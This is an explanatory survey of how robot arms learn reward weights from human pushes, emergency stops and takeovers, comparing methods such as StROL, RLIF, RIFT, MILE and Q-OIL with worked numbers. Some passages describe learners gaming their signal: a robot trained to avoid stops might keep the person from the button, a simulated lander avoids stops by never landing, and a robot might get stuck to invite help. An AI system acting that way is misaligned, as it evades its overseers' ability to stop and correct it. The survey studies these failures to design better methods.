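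Their solution, first published in 2018, is to assume that a person means to change one feature at a time. The robot then has to guess which one. If the person wanted to change only the laptop weight, the ideal push would alter the features in the same way as the robot's own plan would alter if that weight changed. Losey and colleagues write this direction as

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ_i

and choose the weight i for which J_i lines up best with the feature change that the robot observed. Because an arm can't compute these derivatives in real time, they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The guess then reduces to picking the feature that changed most.

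| Feature change (laptop, height) | Update to all features, α = 0.5 | Update to the largest change only |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.15) | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.15, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |

In the top row, the one-feature rule gives exactly what the person wanted if they cared only about the laptop. If they wanted both changes, the robot learns only one of them, and they have to push again to correct the height. The robot can update a different feature at the next moment, so the person can still teach the second preference, but it takes longer.

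The result is worse in the bottom row, where the person still meant to protect the laptop but their push happened to lower the cup more than it moved it sideways. The one-feature rule updates only the height weight, so the robot learns a height preference the person didn't mean to express and learns nothing about the laptop. The all-features rule also wrongly updates the height weight, but it at least moves the laptop weight in the right direction.

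Which feature the robot updates also depends on how the designer scales the features. Halving the laptop feature's values would turn (0.4, 0.3) into (0.2, 0.3), and the robot would update the height instead, although the push was the same. Losey and colleagues therefore scale all features to have the same sensitivity.

Sometimes one feature has to change because another does. In the scene with the vase, the route over the laptop has a 0.4 share of its path above the laptop and no extra length, while the detour has none of its path above the laptop and an extra length of 0.8. A worried person who pushes the arm onto the detour therefore reduces the share above the laptop by 0.4 and increases the extra length by 0.8. Extra length changes the most, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes. The all-features rule makes the same mistake, although it also makes the correct inference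 about the laptop. In their simulations, Losey and colleagues kept the weight on path length fixed, which prevents this error.

### Careful and clumsy simulated people

They compared the two rules on a task with three features: path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The length weight was fixed, so the robot had to learn only the other two. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table, so the true height weight was 0.5. They didn't care how close the cup came to their body, so the true distance weight was 0. The robot started with both weights at 0.

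When the person guided the arm perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour and both reached the true weights. The researchers then simulated a clumsy person whose pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body. Averaged over 100 runs, this person corrected the robot during 5.24 timesteps per run under the all-features rule and 3.56 under the one-feature rule, about a third fewer. Under the all-features rule, the robot wrongly learned early in the run that the person wanted the cup near them, and the person spent much of the second half trying to undo that.

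The all-features rule adds every feature change to the total, so accidental changes caused by the consistent pull towards the body build up over many pushes. If accidental changes were equally likely in either direction, they would tend to cancel out. The task also suited the one-feature rule, because only one weight was wrong to begin with.

### Ten people and an arm that learns

The ten-person user study from Bajcsy's lecture was the first test of the algorithm with real people. Bajcsy and colleagues recruited the participants from the Berkeley community. All had technical backgrounds, but none had experience with the robot, a JACO2 arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup for about 15 seconds and started with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high or take it over a laptop. Each participant tried every task twice with a learning arm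 and twice with one that used only impedance control, and the researchers balanced the order of the two arms across the group.

The researchers assigned participants' preferences because they couldn't observe their true ones. Before each task, they showed participants the arm's original path and the path it was supposed to follow, and asked them to correct the arm with as little pushing as possible. They measured the total force, the time spent pushing and how far the run fell short on the feature that needed fixing. The learning arm did significantly better on all three (p < 0.0001).

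Participants also rated the arms on seven-point scales, on which higher was better.

| Rating | Impedance control alone | Learning from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Required little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Collaborated with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |

The researchers found no significant difference in how predictable the arms were. One participant said that if they pushed hard enough, the learning arm seemed to "fall into another mode" and then did the task correctly. This fits the method, because a push at one point can change the whole path.

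The study is good evidence that an arm that learns from pushes is easier to correct than one that does not. It is weaker evidence for the update rule it used, because it compared that rule with an arm that did not learn. The reward in each task had two features and only one unknown weight, so unintended learning could not occur and the all-features and one-feature rules were identical.

### Which rule works better with real people

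A second study, with twelve participants on the same type of arm, compared the two rules. The reward now had three features: path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. One task started with the wrong weight on height only, and the other started with the wrong weights on both height and cup angle. Participants knew which rule the arm was using and how it worked, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

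| Measure | Only the height weight wrong | Height and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Height on the final learned path | All-features rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with the one-feature rule | Fewer with the one-feature rule |
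| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When only the height needed correcting, the rule that assumes people change one feature at a time protected the cup weight, which was right from the start, but did a worse job of fixing the height, even though its assumption fit the task. Losey and colleagues call this surprising and do not settle on a cause. One possible cause is the failure in the bottom row of the earlier table. If a downward push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot would have ignored the evidence the push gave about height.

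Participants felt that the one-feature rule updated the robot's objective more accurately and left them with less to undo, but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching the task. In simulation, the rule had reduced the number of corrections by a third, but it did not significantly reduce how long or how hard participants pushed compared with the other rule.

Both studies had few participants, almost all of them technically trained. They were correcting towards a path they had just seen, which is easier than working out what they want while the arm is moving. The robot's short list of features also already contained everything that mattered. At home, a person may push the arm because of something missing from the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem.

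### Pushes that overshoot

A push in the right direction can still leave the robot with worse reward weights than before. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from a water pitcher too hard. The robot overreacts, the person pushes it back, and the arm can keep alternating between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it without settling on what the person wants.

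To find out when this happens, Mehta and colleagues treat the weights as a moving point that ought to come to rest at the true weights θ*. Let e = θ* − θ be the current error and g the direction in which the rule moves the weights, which for the all-features rule is the feature change Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). The update is θ + α·g, and it reduces the error only if

α²·‖g‖² − 2α·(e·g) < 0

The push of (0.4, 0.3) gives ‖g‖² = 0.25. Suppose the laptop weight is 0.5 too low and the height weight is correct, so e = (0.5, 0). With α = 0.5, the left side is 0.0625 − 0.2 = −0.1375, so the update reduces the error despite the accidental change in height. But if the laptop weight is only 0.1 too low, the left side is 0.0625 − 0.04 = 0.0225, and the same push increases the error.

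The one-feature rule narrowly avoids this because it ignores the height, so the left side is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 and the error stays the same size. The laptop weight goes from 0.1 too low to 0.1 too high. An equal push in the opposite direction moves it back, which is the oscillation in the pitcher example.

The all-features rule passes the test in the second case if the learning rate α is reduced below 0.32, but the robot then learns less from each push, and the person may have to push more times. No learning rate helps if the push moves the weights away from their true values, because e·g is then negative.

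StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) instead changes the direction of the update. It adds a correction term ĝ from a neural network, which the designer trains before anyone interacts with the arm. The training uses noisy pushes from simulated people with various true weights, and aims to make the left side of the inequality as negative as possible across all of them. In a one-weight example with a laptop, two nearly identical pushes could teach the robot opposite lessons under the original rule. After training, a broad range of pushes taught the robot to avoid the laptop, and the opposite range taught it to ignore the laptop.

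The network can do this only because the designer supplies a list of likely preferences and a model of how people push. When a push is ambiguous, the network learns to shift the reward update towards a preference on the list. In simulations with 100 people correcting an arm, StROL had lower regret than the all-features rule, the one-feature rule and a rule that ignores pushes that the known features can't explain. It kept that advantage when the pushes were noisier than in training. When people's preferences came from a distribution the designer hadn't expected, StROL did only about as well as the other three.

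Mehta and colleagues then had twelve people teach three tasks to a Franka arm with seven joints. Participants spent less time correcting the arm, and regret was lower, with StROL than with the one-feature rule or the rule that ignores unexplained pushes. With the other two rules, some participants gave up after a few corrections and left the arm with a poor path. But the list of behaviours used to train StROL had only three or four entries, and it included the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks. Much of StROL's advantage may therefore come from information the robot was given beforehand.

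That knowledge can also stop someone with an unusual preference from teaching the robot. If the designer lets the correction term outweigh the original rule, the robot settles on one of the expected preferences whatever the person does. Mehta and colleagues avoid this by never letting ĝ be larger than g. They recommend giving ĝ less influence when the designer has no reliable list of expected preferences.

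### What the robot did before the push

All these rules start from the moment of the push and compare the plan with its corrected version. They don't account for the person having watched the arm for a while before choosing when to step in. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also uses this timing, with 876 corrections from 120 people. One version of the method assumes that the person judges the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse until they intervene. Another assumes that they judge it to improve at first and then get worse.

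Comparing the corrected path with the plan worked well for inferring where the person wanted the robot to go. Comparing the moments before the push with one another worked better for predicting when people would intervene. Combining the two did well on both tests, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Neither test measures the reward directly, since nobody can observe it. Wang and Fitzgerald also note that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot is failing at its task.

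## Learning from stops and takeovers

Pushing the arm gives the robot at least a direction, but pressing the off button doesn't. The robot can still learn a reward from the stop by treating the frozen trajectory as better than the planned one, as in the model from Jeon and colleagues. The stop provides at most one bit of information, but the robot can combine it with a demonstration or a comparison and use the resulting reward weights in another kitchen.

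Alternatively, the designer can skip the reward function and train the robot to avoid stops. The robot gets −1 whenever the person stops it and 0 at every other moment, and it searches by trial and error for the behaviour with the highest total. This needs no list of features and no guess about what the person was comparing. But the highest possible total is 0, and a robot that never takes the cup out of the cabinet gets it too. (So does one that keeps the person away from the button, which is a separate problem.)

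### Behaviour as a point in a polytope

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out how much stop avoidance leaves undecided. They describe a policy by its *state-action visitation*, the share of time the robot spends taking each action a in each situation s:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·P(the robot is in s and takes a at time t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Each policy's shares are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies, including those that choose at random, fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube, usually with many more dimensions.

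Suppose the robot makes only one decision, at the cabinet. It can leave the cup there, carry it over the laptop or carry it around the laptop. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, and the polytope is a triangle with one option at each corner. The policy of always going around the laptop is at one corner, and the policy of choosing each option with equal probability is at the center.

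Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the person stops the robot when it takes action a in situation s. The overall rate of stops is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a)·φ(s, a)

This rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the points where it is lowest form a *face* of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or a flat side. If the person stops every run over the laptop and nothing else, the lowest rate is zero, and every point on the edge between "leave the cup" and "go round" has that rate.

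Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the person's stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on that face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the stops. Suppose leaving the cup in the cabinet has a true reward of 0 and the detour 8. The difference along the edge is 8, so the robot can learn almost nothing about how well it is doing from avoiding stops. If the person also stopped the robot for standing idle, only the "go round" corner would remain, and the difference would be 0.

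A large face is harmless if all the policies on it have similar rewards. For example, if the robot could pass the laptop on either side and the person didn't care which, there would be many stop-free policies and no reason to choose among them. But the robot can't check whether the rewards are similar, because that requires knowing the true reward.

In longer tasks, the robot may also have to avoid actions that never provoke a stop themselves. For example, people may not object when the arm moves into a narrow gap behind the laptop. But if the only way out is over the keyboard and the robot has to keep moving, someone will eventually stop it.

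### The lander that never lands

RLIF, a method Luo and colleagues published in 2024, trains a robot on the stop penalty alone. It uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which gives the robot a small bonus for keeping its actions random wherever the reward doesn't favour one action over another.

Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF on Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing area. They wrote a rule that stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A craft can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. The craft trained with RLIF learned to avoid stops, as intended, but it did so by staying away from the ground and did not land.

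RLIF works well if the person stops every action that differs from the best one, because the face then shrinks to a single point. The face is much larger if the person watches closely only when the cup is near the laptop.

### Adding a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), starts from a *prior policy*, π₀. The designer usually obtains it by training the robot to copy some demonstrations. It should contain useful information about the task while still being far from good enough. RIFT then looks for the policy π that maximises

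Σ γᵗ·(−φ(s, a) − ω·KL(π ‖ π₀))

The first term penalises stops, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The second uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number ω sets the weight of the second penalty.

Their main theorem describes what happens as ω shrinks towards zero, provided that some policy avoids every stop. The robot then behaves as if it were doing maximum-entropy reinforcement learning using only the stop-free actions, with the reward

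r(s, a) = log π₀(a | s)

The more likely an action is under the prior, the higher its reward. RLIF corresponds to a prior that treats all actions as equally likely, which amounts to giving every action a reward of zero. Once the robot has learned to avoid stops, RLIF gives it no further goal.

For a single decision, the theorem reduces to removing the options the person stops and scaling up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

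| Policy | Leave the cup | Over the laptop | Round the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful prior | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| RIFT from the useful prior | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Poor prior | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| RIFT from the poor prior | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| RLIF | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

With RIFT and the useful prior, the robot delivers the coffee safely in 75% of runs, compared with 50% under RLIF. With the poor prior, it does so in only 20%. The robot carried the cup over the laptop equally often under either prior, and RIFT eliminated those runs in both cases. The gap between 75% and 20% comes entirely from how the robot behaved under each prior in the other runs.

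Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT never increases the rate of stops relative to the prior, for any ω. RLIF has no such guarantee, because a large bonus for randomness can make a careful robot move over the laptop again. RIFT's guarantee covers only stops, however. They also prove that no method can always choose well among the remaining policies, because whenever the face contains at least two points, some reward function makes the chosen policy worse than another.

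### Late stops, false stops and poor priors

The experiments comparing RIFT with RLIF used a simulated expert that stopped the robot when its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold made the stops less informative. RIFT outperformed RLIF on Lunar Lander and on two simulated walking and running tasks. The gap was widest when the stops were uninformative and the prior was good.

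They also made the stops less reliable. The table shows how often the lander succeeded.

| Problem with the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Every stop comes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Every stop comes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False stops in 80% of otherwise good runs | 47% | 92% |
| False stops in 99% of otherwise good runs | 59% | 61% |
| The expert misses 99% of the moments that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

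RLIF's results varied a lot between repetitions, so small differences in them mean little, but its collapse at a delay of 32 steps is clear. By the time the stop arrives, the robot is doing something else, so the penalty applies to the wrong action. RIFT still worked with the delay, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that was due to learning from the stops and how much to the prior.

False stops hurt RIFT more than missed stops because they end the run early, so the robot never observes what would have come next. When nearly every good run contained a false stop, RIFT lost its advantage.

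Pronovost and colleagues tested an uninformative prior by training a policy on the stop penalty alone and then using it as the prior for RIFT. The policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate. This fits the theorem, since the prior contained no information beyond the stops.

In another test, the stopping rule covered only horizontal movement, so it did not prevent some of the craft trained with RIFT from crashing into the ground. The researchers also tried rules so strict that they would have stopped the expert. Under these rules, the craft learned to descend more slowly than the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back to try landing again. So the robot can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but those solutions are shaped by the rule, even when the rule is stricter than the task requires.

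An emergency stop ends the run, so a programmer might record it as the end of the task. The robot then loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, and this loss outweighs everything else. Even when the researchers set the stop penalty to zero, the craft learned to avoid stops no matter what, and its success rate collapsed. To remedy this, they ended the run but still counted the reward the robot could have expected to earn from that point.

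### When silence is evidence

Amin and colleagues' ellipsoid method ignores the evidence in a person's silence. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a model called MILE that uses it. In simplified form, the probability that the person takes over is

P(takeover) = F(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

F is the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c is the burden of interrupting, such as the effort of getting up and grabbing the arm. The robot's expected value depends on what the person *believes* the robot will do, because people often step in before anything has gone wrong.

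That belief makes the timing of a stop hard to interpret. Suppose one person stops the arm 30 centimetres from the laptop and another waits until it is 5 centimetres away. The first may care more about the laptop, or may have seen the arm make mistakes before and expect another. To tell these explanations apart, the robot has to learn both the person's preferences and what the person expects it to do. MILE trains a model of each.

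The cost c determines how much the robot can learn from silence. The table compares a robot whose action is worse than the person's by 1 with one whose action is just as good.

| Cost of interrupting | Takeover if the robot is worse | Takeover if the robot is as good | How much silence favours "as good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 1.2 to 1 |

A person who doesn't interrupt the robot is probably satisfied if interrupting is easy, but their silence is weak evidence of satisfaction if interrupting is a nuisance, because they may be putting up with a bad run.

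All of this assumes that somebody is watching. Bıyık counts the absence of an intervention as positive feedback only if the person is present and able to intervene, and the robot knows it. If interrupting carries a penalty of 0.5 and the person doesn't intervene in ten runs, a robot that assumes constant attention puts the odds that its behaviour is as good as the person's own, rather than worse, at about 3,200 to 1. If the person pays attention to each run with a probability of one half, the correct odds are about 13 to 1. If the person was equally likely to have watched all ten runs or none of them, the odds are only 1.02 to 1, so the lack of intervention is almost no evidence.

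The robot could use other information, such as camera images that show whether the person is facing the arm, but a person can face the arm while thinking about something else. The people in the studies below had agreed to supervise a robot, so their silence was probably more informative than silence in a kitchen would be.

### Reading a takeover as a forecast

A person who intervenes early reacts to something that hasn't happened yet. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) make that explicit by showing the person a forecast. In their driving simulator, a line of dots marks where the car will go over the next ten steps (one second) if it keeps doing what it is doing. If the dots run into another car, the person takes over.

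With most methods, a robot learns from a takeover only what to do at the moment it happens. In one method, the robot also applies the person's action to the first L positions it predicts it would have reached without the takeover. At each one, it records that the person's action was better than its own and trains its policy to prefer that action. The robot therefore also learns what to do in dangerous positions that it never reached because the person intervened.

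The person never said what they would do in those later positions, though. Steering left may be right now and wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the person's:

shortfall = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

Here ε is the error left over from training. δ_dist measures the mismatch between the positions in the training data and those the robot visits on its own, and it shrinks as L grows. δ_pref measures how often the copied action is wrong for its position, and it grows with L. The best L balances the two. In the driving tests, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4 steps and eventually fell as L increased further.

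With a human supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, the method reached a success rate of 76% on roads that weren't in its training. The person was in control for 2,900 of those steps. The next best method, Proxy Value Propagation, reached 46% with the person in control for 4,900 steps. A policy trained only to copy 20,000 steps of human driving never succeeded.

In tests with a simulated supervisor, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% when the robot only imitated the takeovers and 4% when it used only the preferences, so the method needs both. It also learned two simulated arm tasks, wiping a table and placing a ring over a cylinder, but only from simulated supervisors. The method assumes that the person's actions are always right.

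When the display shows a person the forecast, the robot can infer fairly well what they were reacting to. Without a display, the person has to imagine the robot arm's next move, and the robot has to infer what they imagined.

### Takeovers that follow a stall

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) looked at what the robot had been doing before people stepped in. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a near-perfect policy for each task, which let them estimate the value of every situation and action.

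Before a takeover, unlike at other times, the value of the robot's situation had typically been flat or falling for a while. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good at takeovers as at other times, so people don't seem to have been reacting to single bad actions.

The pattern held for every participant and every task. However, according to the study's description, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the result partly reflects their instructions.

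Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the pattern into a simple model. The probability of a takeover is α if

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

and β otherwise, where V is the value of the situation and δ is the least progress the person will tolerate. They tested it on human data they hadn't used for fitting.

| Model of when people take over | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
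|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The current action is bad | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress is too small | 18% | 61% |

The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. Recent progress partly explains when people take over, but much of the timing remains unexplained.

Wang and Fitzgerald's results on physical corrections also suggest that the robot's behaviour before a correction is informative. The version of their model based on the assumption that behaviour steadily worsens predicted when people would step in to within 0.94 seconds on average. Versions trained only on how the corrected path differed from the plan were off by 1.12 to 1.18 seconds. Shuffling the order of the forecast's input values increased the error for five of the six models tested, so the order contained information.

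Their result doesn't independently confirm that people react to falling value, because the model learned the values by assuming that they fall before people intervene. Every run in the data also ended in a correction, so the model only had to predict when the person would intervene. The test therefore doesn't show what to infer when a person doesn't intervene.

### What this means for models of the current action

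Suppose the arm hovers beside the vase for three seconds and then sets off correctly round the laptop. The person, who lost patience during the wait, takes over just as the arm starts to move. A robot that penalises whatever it was doing when the person took over learns not to start the detour. RLIF assigns its penalty this way, which is why delayed stops degrade its performance so badly.

A robot that learns a reward from the stop can make a similar mistake. The frozen and planned trajectories are identical until the person presses stop, so the hovering cancels out when the robot compares them. They differ only in what comes after, which was the good part of the plan, so the robot infers that the person would rather have the cup frozen beside the vase than carried safely to the table.

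People may wait to see whether a robot recovers from a bad move before they take over, so the robot has to treat a takeover as a judgement on the last few seconds. This makes it less certain which of its actions was at fault, so each takeover narrows down the reward less. The robot also has to go longer without a takeover before it can treat the lack of one as approval.

The choice of supervisor model also affects which learning methods look good in simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two tasks and ranked the methods by final success. Simulated people who followed the progress model produced the same ranking as the real people, while those who reacted to single bad actions produced a different one. The test was small, but Pronovost and colleagues' default expert reacts to single bad actions, so their results might differ with real supervisors.

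### How good the takeovers are

In a takeover, the person also shows the robot what to do, and many methods copy this as they would a demonstration. The robot may then learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them, a risk Pronovost and colleagues cite from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues. If the person always steers the cup back from the edge of the laptop, a robot that copies only the steering learns to go to the edge and then turn back.

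The takeovers in the *Q-OIL* study were also worse than ordinary demonstrations. People's actions during takeovers led to the goal in 3.16 times as many steps, on average, as the best action in the same situation, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from success than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

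These figures measure quality by speed, so a person who moves slowly on purpose to avoid spilling the coffee scores poorly. The figures are still a good reason not to treat a takeover as a perfect demonstration.

Q-OIL, a learning method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, treats takeovers as hints about what to try. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for the actions the person took. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of that bonus back to the moments before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get stuck so that somebody helps it. The method prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's next attempts. The other ignores the bonus, and only this one is used to pass value back to earlier moments. The bonus fades as the robot improves and people step in less often.

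Q-OIL was tested on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of 30 trials, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the takeovers never completed the task. Q-OIL also needed only 17 takeovers during training, compared with 36 for the other method. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30%.

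These robots already had a signal for success, such as whether the bottle was in the pocket, and the takeovers helped them succeed sooner. The cup robot has no signal for how much a person minds coffee above the keyboard, so it would have to infer that from the takeovers, including the clumsy ones.

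## Adding up signals over a long period of use

A robot arm that stays in one kitchen for a year receives a mixture of signals. Someone demonstrates the cup task on the first day, pushes the arm a few times over the next weeks and hits the off button in the second month. The robot has to combine these signals into one estimate of the weights.

Jeon and colleagues do this by multiplying. If the signals c₁ to cₙ are independent given θ, then

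P(c₁, …, cₙ | θ) = Πᵢ [exp(βᵢ·R(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ·R(ψᵢ(c′)))]

Each factor is the Boltzmann formula with that signal's own choice set, grounding and β. The robot can multiply its belief by one factor at a time, so its belief after Monday's push is its starting belief for Tuesday's stop.

Suppose the robot again considers only two sets of weights, the worried person's (−5, −2) and the hurried person's (−1, −4), and that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to both. During a trial period, the arm always takes the straight route and only records what people do. The person first demonstrates the detour. They could instead have shown the straight route or the corner route, which passes over the corner of the laptop and has feature values (0.2, 0.1). Later they push the arm from the straight route onto the corner route, and later still they stop it just before it reaches the laptop.

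| Signal | β | Probability with worried weights | Probability with hurried weights | Belief in worried weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the detour | 1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Push onto the corner route | 2 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Stop before the laptop | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

The order of the signals doesn't affect the final 0.90. The robot could delete each signal after using it, because the belief already contains everything the model can extract from that signal. But if the designer later changes a β or adds a feature for the vase, the robot has to recompute its belief from the original signals, so it should keep a log of them.

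### A separate β for each kind of signal

If the robot had used β = 2 for all three signals, its belief in the worried weights would have ended at 0.98. The person's behavior would have been the same, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the designer's choice of β.

Designers have usually set β to a constant, whatever the type or quality of the signal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating how reliably people choose can make both the learned reward and the resulting behaviour much worse. Fitting β to human data for each type of signal gave better results, even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe.

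A designer can fit β by telling people which reward to pursue and counting how often they choose the better of two options. If the better option's reward is higher by 1 and people choose it with probability P, then β = ln(P / (1 − P)). For example, β is 2 for pushes if people push the right way 88% of the time, and 0.5 for stops if they press the button at the right moment 62% of the time.

At home nobody knows the true reward, and doubling β has the same effect as doubling θ, so the robot can't work out the scale of either one separately. It can still learn how the βs for different kinds of signal compare, because every signal depends on the same θ. If someone's comparisons fit one set of weights closely and their pushes scatter widely around it, the pushes need a lower β.

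Ghosal and colleagues also found that when people act very suboptimally, comparisons can give more information than demonstrations, even with the same β for both. An invented example shows how this can happen. The robot's only information is that the weight on one feature is either +1 or −1. Of 100 paths, one has a feature value of +1, one has −1 and the other 98 have 0. At β = 0.5, a comparison between the +1 and −1 paths gives 0.16 bits on average. A demonstration gives 0.004 bits, because the person nearly always shows one of the 98 paths with value 0. At β = 10, both signals give almost exactly 1 bit.

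### The choice of signal as evidence

When a person stops the arm although they could have pushed it, that choice is itself evidence. Jeon and colleagues call it the *meta-choice* and model it in two stages. The person picks a kind of signal with probability

P(kind i | θ) = exp(β₀·Rᵢ(θ)) / Σ exp(β₀·Rⱼ(θ))

and then picks a particular push, stop or instruction of that kind by the usual formula. Rᵢ(θ) is the average reward that a person with weights θ would get by using kind i, and β₀ measures how carefully they choose between kinds.

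The extra evidence can weaken a conclusion as well as strengthen it. Suppose the person in the cup task can only stop the arm or leave it alone. If β is 1, a stop is 2.1 times as likely with the worried weights as with the hurried ones. If the person can also push the arm onto the detour, and we treat the three options as a single choice, the ratio drops to 1.3, because a worried person would often have pushed the arm round the laptop instead of stopping it, and still got their coffee.

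Jeon and colleagues tested the two-stage model with a simulated person and a robot that had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so stopping was the best choice. A robot that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that ignored the meta-choice. In another layout, a correction was best, and the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered because the person had not used the off button. Taking the meta-choice into account also reduced regret in new layouts, and the benefit grew with β₀.

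Jeon and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong β₀. When the simulated person chose between signals with at least moderate care, the error did little harm to the robot's belief. When the person chose at random and the robot assumed they didn't, its belief was far off and its regret was high. They conclude that the robot should drop this assumption for people who choose between signals poorly. People also choose signals for reasons unrelated to the trajectory. For example, someone may press the off button because it is closer than the arm.

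### Ten pushes against one fault

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if someone who already knew θ could not use one signal to better predict the next. Jeon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable during training, when the designer decides which kind of signal to ask for. They point out that it fails once people can choose which kind to give, because what a person does then depends on which other kinds the robot can understand.

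Adding up signals can also fail when every signal is a push. Suppose the robot's camera locates the laptop five centimetres from its true position, so the arm passes too close every morning and the person pushes it away. Each push is twice as likely if the person has the worried weights. After ten mornings the robot multiplies ten factors of 2 and puts the odds in favour of those weights at 1,024 to 1. But the same camera error caused all ten pushes. If anyone who pushed once would have pushed on the other nine mornings too, the odds should still be 2 to 1.

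Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for n measurements that all have the same correlation ρ with one another:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Ten measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above 2. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to pushes, but it shows how quickly repetition stops helping. The same problem arises within a single push if the robot updates its weights at every moment of contact, because a person who leans on the arm for longer does not give the robot a new reason to change them at each moment.

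### Learning from a sequence of corrections

A robot can also learn more from dependent signals by interpreting them together than by interpreting them separately. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves the bag towards the right side but squeezes or stretches it, and a push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without the second concludes that the person doesn't mind if the bag is squeezed or stretched.

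In an invented version, the robot considers two hypothetical people. Both give progress towards the right side a weight of 4, but one gives distortion of the bag a weight of −4 and the other a weight of 0. The actual person starts with a gentle push (progress 0.5, distortion 0.5), then moves the second arm to finish the job (progress 1, distortion 0). They could have started with a hard shove instead (progress 1, distortion 1.5).

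| Reward | Cares about the side and the bag | Cares only about the side |
|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0 | 0 |
| After the gentle first push | 0 | 2 |
| After a hard first push instead | −2 | 4 |
| After the second push | 4 | 4 |

If the robot treats each push as a separate comparison with β = 1, the two pushes have a combined probability of 0.49 for the person who cares about the bag and 0.78 for the one who doesn't, so the robot favours the wrong person.

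The paper's method scores the whole sequence of K corrections:

D = Σ α^(K−t)·R(ξₜ) − γ·Σ‖pushₜ‖²

Here ξₜ is the trajectory after correction t, α (between 0 and 1) gives earlier trajectories less influence, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The robot approximates the likelihood as exp(D − D*), where D* is the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have reached under the same weights.

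With α = 0.5 and effort left out, the gentle sequence scores 4 for the person who cares about the bag, their highest possible score. For the person who doesn't care, it scores 5, but the hard shove would have scored 6. The likelihoods are therefore 1 and 0.37, so the robot correctly favours the person who cares about the bag.

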